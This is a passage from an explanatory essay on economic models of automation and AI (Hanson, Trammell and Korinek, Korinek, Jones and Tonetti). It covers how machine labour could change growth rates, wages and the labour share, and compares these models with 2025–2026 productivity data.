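Hanson considers his estimate conservative, because general technology improves no faster in the booming economy than before. When he lets technology improve with experience, moving less than 4 percent of labour's exponent to machines cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Moving slightly more leaves no steady growth rate, and the model then behaves like Roodman's accelerating economy. But his assumptions that owners can build machine workers instantly and that the machines never wear out raise the estimated growth rate.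 An 18-month doubling time is about 40 times as long as the two weeks Hanson extrapolated from history, so the model supports the idea of a new growth mode much better than it supports that speed.

### What happens to wages

Before the threshold, wages rise in proportion to output per person. Afterwards they can't exceed the cost of a machine worker, which halves every two years if the interest rate is constant. In the example above, a wage of £40,000 falls to £20,000 after two years and £10,000 after four. Hanson notes that wages could drop below what a person needs to live on. This is Malthus's mechanism with machines as the growing population, except that investors can add machine workers as fast as they want, without waiting for a generation to grow up.

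People who own capital can still become richer, because total output is growing quickly. Wages can recover if customers insist on human service for its own sake. If exclusively human jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, wages rise with output again, and output doubles every 27 months.

Hanson also models the automation of one job at a time. Computers first replace people in the jobs where people have the smallest advantage. Work in each job makes work in the others more valuable, so cheap computing at first raises wages in the jobs people still do. Eventually so few of these jobs are left that wages fall almost as fast as computer prices, unless people's advantage in the last jobs is large enough to outweigh the price decline. The shift to machines can be quick. If people's advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th, and output per person grows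 by 22 percent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years.

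## Trammell and Korinek's models of automated production

Trammell and Korinek put many models, including Hanson's model of machine labour, into a common notation in a review they revised in September 2025 and published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. The September 2025 version does not list Hansen and Prescott among its references, but one of its models has almost the same structure as theirs, with labour in place of land.

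Trammell and Korinek start with an economy like today's, in which scarce labour limits output because machines are not gross substitutes for it. In developed countries, technology that makes workers more productive has advanced by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. Their central question is whether AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

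### A sector that needs no workers

In the two-sector model, some capital works alongside people and the rest works alone:

Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)ᵅ(BL)¹⁻ᵅ

K is capital, L is labour and B is technology that makes workers more productive. A fraction z of capital is equipment for workers, and the rest is robots. A is the yearly output of one unit of capital in the robot sector. Since people can turn output into new machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

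Nobody builds robots while capital earns more alongside workers. If all capital works there, an extra unit adds αY/K to output, so the switch condition is

A > αY/K

If α is 1/3 and the capital stock is worth three years' output, the right-hand side is 1/9, so the robot sector starts operating once £100 worth of robots can produce more than about £11 of output a year without human labour.

As in Hansen and Prescott's model, the threshold stays constant while the new technology improves. Here, it does so because capital grows at the same rate as output and the return on capital doesn't change. If A starts at 0.05 and grows by 2 percent a year, it passes the threshold of 0.11 after about 40 years. Until then, its growth doesn't affect total output.

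Once the robot sector is open, capital moves into it until the return is A in both sectors. If A jumps from 0.11 to 0.2, 59 percent of the existing capital moves from the sector that employs workers to the robot sector before anyone can build more. Output rises by 10 percent, wages fall by a quarter, and the labour share drops from 67 to 45 percent.

Labour has the role in these models that land has in Hansen and Prescott's. The old sector, which relies on labour, never closes, because wages can adjust to what it can pay, as farm rents did. But its share of the economy shrinks, and so does labour's share of income, much as American farmland lost value relative to GDP.

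| | Hansen and Prescott | Two-sector automation model |
|---|---|---|
| Input the new sector does without | Land | Labour |
| Inputs that move to the new sector | Labour and capital | Capital |
| What holds the threshold steady | Population growth | Capital accumulation |
| Growth after the switch | Settles at a constant rate | Keeps rising as robots improve |

Robots can be profitable well before they speed up long-run growth. Suppose people always save a fifth of output and a twentieth of the capital stock wears out each year. With capital worth three years' output, the economy without robots grows by about 1.7 percent a year (0.2/3 − 0.05). Robots that reproduce themselves multiply at a rate of 0.2A − 0.05, which is faster only if A is above 1/3, three times the 0.11 at which the first robots become profitable. Between 0.11 and 0.33, robots reduce labour's share of income, but growth eventually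 returns to its old rate. If A reaches 1, the economy grows by 15 percent a year. Growth takes off sooner if people save more as the return on capital rises.

After that, growth accelerates as long as A increases. Researchers also have more reason to improve machines than to make workers more productive, because labour no longer limits output. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

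### When wages rise and when they fall

Better robots draw capital away from workers, who then have less equipment and produce less. In the two-sector model, this outweighs the growth of workers' own productivity unless

g_B > g_A × α/(1 − α)

where g_B and g_A are the growth rates of B and A. With α at 1/3, the fraction on the right is one half. If B grows by 2 percent a year, wages rise as long as A grows by less than 4 percent. At any faster rate they fall, although the economy as a whole is getting richer.

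Workers do better under other assumptions. If people and machines are gross substitutes but not perfect ones, adding machines still makes each worker slightly more productive, and with enough machines the total gain is large. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, wages grow half as fast as output even if B is constant, though the labour share still goes to zero.

Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. Immigrants with the same mix of skills as the existing population leave wages unchanged once investors have built enough capital for the larger workforce. Immigrants with different skills raise the total earnings of existing workers, though workers in some occupations lose out. They also note that horses and sailboats lost most of their uses to engines, but total spending on them did not fall towards zero. This precedent is only mildly reassuring, because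 if total spending on human labour held steady in a much richer economy, labour's share of income would still be tiny.

The switch can also come about without any improvement in robots. In another of the review's models, capital is either equipment or robots that substitute perfectly for people:

Y = A(zK)ᵅ(L + θ(1 − z)K)¹⁻ᵅ

Here A is TFP, and θ is the number of workers that one unit of capital can replace. A robot that does one person's job therefore costs 1/θ. An extra unit of equipment adds αY/K to output, while a unit of capital in the form of robots adds θ times the wage, or θ(1 − α)Y/L. Robots pay once the second amount is larger, which means that

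K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α)

With α at 1/3, robots become worth buying once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. If a robot costs £400,000 and capital per worker starts at £100,000 and grows by 2 percent a year, that takes 35 years. The wage a robot saves rises over that time while the robot's price does not fall, which is the same logic as in Hanson's 2001 model.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines able to do all work are possible at any cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. Hansen and Prescott also argue that a switch in technology is inevitable, but their argument depends on flat wages rather than rising ones. Applied in sequence, the two models imply that industrialisation leads to full automation, since wages began their long rise only after industrialisation.

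Once robots are in use, further investment no longer raises wages, because investors can add robots as easily as equipment. TFP growth still raises wages, and they fall only if θ grows more than 1/α times as fast as TFP (three times as fast in this example).

### Machine workers on fixed land

There is a second way to draw the historical parallel, in which land keeps its own role and machines take that of Malthus's growing population. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and machines alike. Both do work, both need resources for their upkeep, and the number of each grows when it receives more than that. Output is

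Y = Tᵅ(AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

where T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy, and the subscripts h and m stand for humans and machines. If there are no machines, the population grows until output per person just covers a person's upkeep, sₕ. A machine is worth having if it adds more to output than its own upkeep, sₘ. Because of diminishing returns, an additional worker adds only the fraction 1 − α of average output, so the condition is

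(1 − α)Aₘ/sₘ > Aₕ/sₕ

With α at 0.3, a machine has to do 43 percent more work than a person for each pound of upkeep.

Past this threshold, machines at first benefit people if people own the land and the machines. The land then yields more and can support a larger human population. But investment in machines continues until each one earns only its upkeep, and people who do the same work earn sₘAₕ/Aₘ, which halves each time machine productivity doubles.

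In Korinek's model, human wages and the human population go to zero in the long run unless people keep ownership of everything, human goods require none of the scarce resources that machines use, or the upkeep of machines depends on some human work. The fall in population depends on Malthus's assumption that population follows income, but the fall in wages does not. In a later talk, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), Korinek identifies the scarcity of resources that nobody can reproduce as the mechanism that endangers humanity. The remedies he lists include a subsistence income for everyone and property that only humans may own.

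Fixed resources also limit growth. Trammell and Korinek add them to the production function as W:

Y = A F(K, L)^ᾱ W^(1 − ᾱ)

F combines capital and labour, whose joint share of income is ᾱ. Once machines can do all the work, people can accumulate everything in F by building more machines. Output then grows at the rate of TFP growth, g_A, plus ᾱ times the growth of capital. In the long run capital and output grow at the same rate, g, so

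g = g_A + ᾱg, or g = g_A/(1 − ᾱ)

Before automation, the same formula applies with capital's share alone in place of ᾱ, because investment doesn't increase the number of workers. If that share is 0.33 and TFP grows 1 percent a year, growth is 1.5 percent a year, as in the Solow model. Natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income today, so automation could raise the share to 0.95, which would raise growth to 20 percent a year.

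Long-run growth is very sensitive to the resource share. It is 10 percent a year when the share is 10 percent, but 3.3 percent when the share is 30 percent, the figure Hansen and Prescott use for land on farms. The formula does not show how long the economy takes to reach its new growth rate. With the saving and depreciation rates used above, and output starting at a third of the capital stock, an economy in which machines did all the work would grow by 2.6 percent a year at first, about 6 percent after 50 years and 9.5 percent after a century. A rapid transition requires machines that are much more productive from the start, faster technical progress or much higher saving.

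This version comes closest to Hansen and Prescott's single step from one constant growth rate to another. Without a fixed resource, the same steady TFP growth makes the growth rate rise without end. The table gives the long-run results if researchers concentrate on improving machines. The labour share goes to zero in all four cases.

| | Growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed resource, imperfect substitutes | Keeps accelerating | Rise ever faster |
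| No fixed resource, perfect substitutes | Keeps accelerating | Stagnate |
| Fixed resource, imperfect substitutes | Higher constant rate | Rise or fall |
| Fixed resource, perfect substitutes | Higher constant rate | Fall towards zero |

In the third case, wages rise if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 1/(1 − ᾱ). This limit is 20 when the resource share is 5 percent, so wages rise for a wide range of elasticities, but it is only 3.3 when the share is 30 percent.

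These results assume that the resource share stays constant. If resources and machines are gross complements, the share rises towards one as machines multiply, and growth slows to the pace at which people learn to use resources more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen soon. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface, and the rare-earth metals in electronics are widespread in low concentrations. But many studies put the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs well below one over short periods, though it rises over longer ones. So resources could limit a sudden boom in machine-building more than their current 5 percent share suggests.

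All these models take technical progress as given, as Hansen and Prescott do. If machines also do research, the feedback between output and ideas resumes. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that a permanent doubling of research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 26 percent. By these estimates, automating research alone would not produce an explosion, but automating both research and production would, even with a resource share of 5 percent. The equations then become those of Kremer's population model, with machines in place of people.

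### Whether a switch has begun

Aggregate statistics could reveal a robot sector that is already growing, but they can't show how close an unprofitable technology is to becoming profitable. Trammell and Korinek use tests that William Nordhaus devised and find no sign of a switch in data up to 2025. Capital and labour remained gross complements, growth was not rising, and information technology was not taking over the capital stock. Capital's share of income had risen modestly at most, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI. The supply chains for robots and computers showed little sign that machines were starting to multiply by themselves.

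American productivity has since grown at an ordinary pace. Output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1 percent a year between late 2019 and mid-2026, the same as the average since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau recorded an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but single quarters are erratic. Over the full year to that quarter, productivity rose by 2.1 percent, according to its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

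The labour share looks more like what the models predict. It fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in a Bureau of Labor Statistics series that starts in 1947. But most of the decline came before today's AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) includes a chart showing that the share was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. In the two-sector model, the labour share can fall while growth stays normal if A is between 0.11 and 0.33. That would require a growing part of the capital stock to work without people, and the data to 2025 gave no sign of this.

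Extensive automation is also compatible with ordinary growth. In the review's task-based model, output requires many different tasks that are gross complements, and machines gradually take over more of them. Each time the number of human tasks halves, people can put twice as much work into each remaining one. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and capital is abundant, automating 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year makes workers about 2 percent more productive, and wages rise. Machines and people become perfect substitutes at the margin only when automation outpaces the supply of capital. Trammell and Korinek describe simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages rise for a while and then fall.

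Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a model of this type to explain why growth might accelerate slowly. They estimate that TFP in American private business would hardly have grown between 1950 and 2023 if machines had done only the tasks they did in 1950. Machines kept getting better, but output would have been held back by "weak links," the tasks left to people, who improve slowly. They project that output would be only 4 percent above a constant-growth path by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060.

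These numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines do, and they warned in January that the results could change. At that point they put the growth of capital's productivity at least 5 percentage points a year above labour's, but by March they had lowered that to 3 points. In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that automation will come sooner than they assume. Bayesian Investor reports that their fastest scenario gives 13 percent growth in 2040, and expects at least 30 percent instead.

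The deeper disagreement is whether any essential task will always need a person. If a few do, then in Jones and Tonetti's model labour eventually receives all income, and growth slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Trammell and Korinek argue that people have a finite set of abilities, so machines that matched all of them could do any new task too. Both outcomes follow from similar equations, and in Jones and Tonetti's simulations output per person is much the same for 75 years in either case, so the historical data used to fit the model can't show which to expect. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that growth speeds up only after machines perform the vast majority of weak links.

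Charles Jones also co-authored much faster scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute of the AI company Anthropic. The paper models the American economy up to 2030. GDP in that year is 1.6 percent higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent in the substantial one and 32 percent in the extreme one. The tasks are gross complements here too, so the gap from the 4 percent projected for 2040 comes largely from assumptions about how quickly AI spreads and how much it can do.

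In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15 percent a year, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than without AI. Wages in all other jobs are 34 percent higher, because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so physical work remains scarce. Even in this scenario, therefore, the economy does not switch to production without people, as it does in the two-sector model.

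Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They note that AI has had muted effects on the labour market so far, which could mean its effects will stay small or that a much larger change is only beginning. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the figures for 2026 do little to distinguish them.
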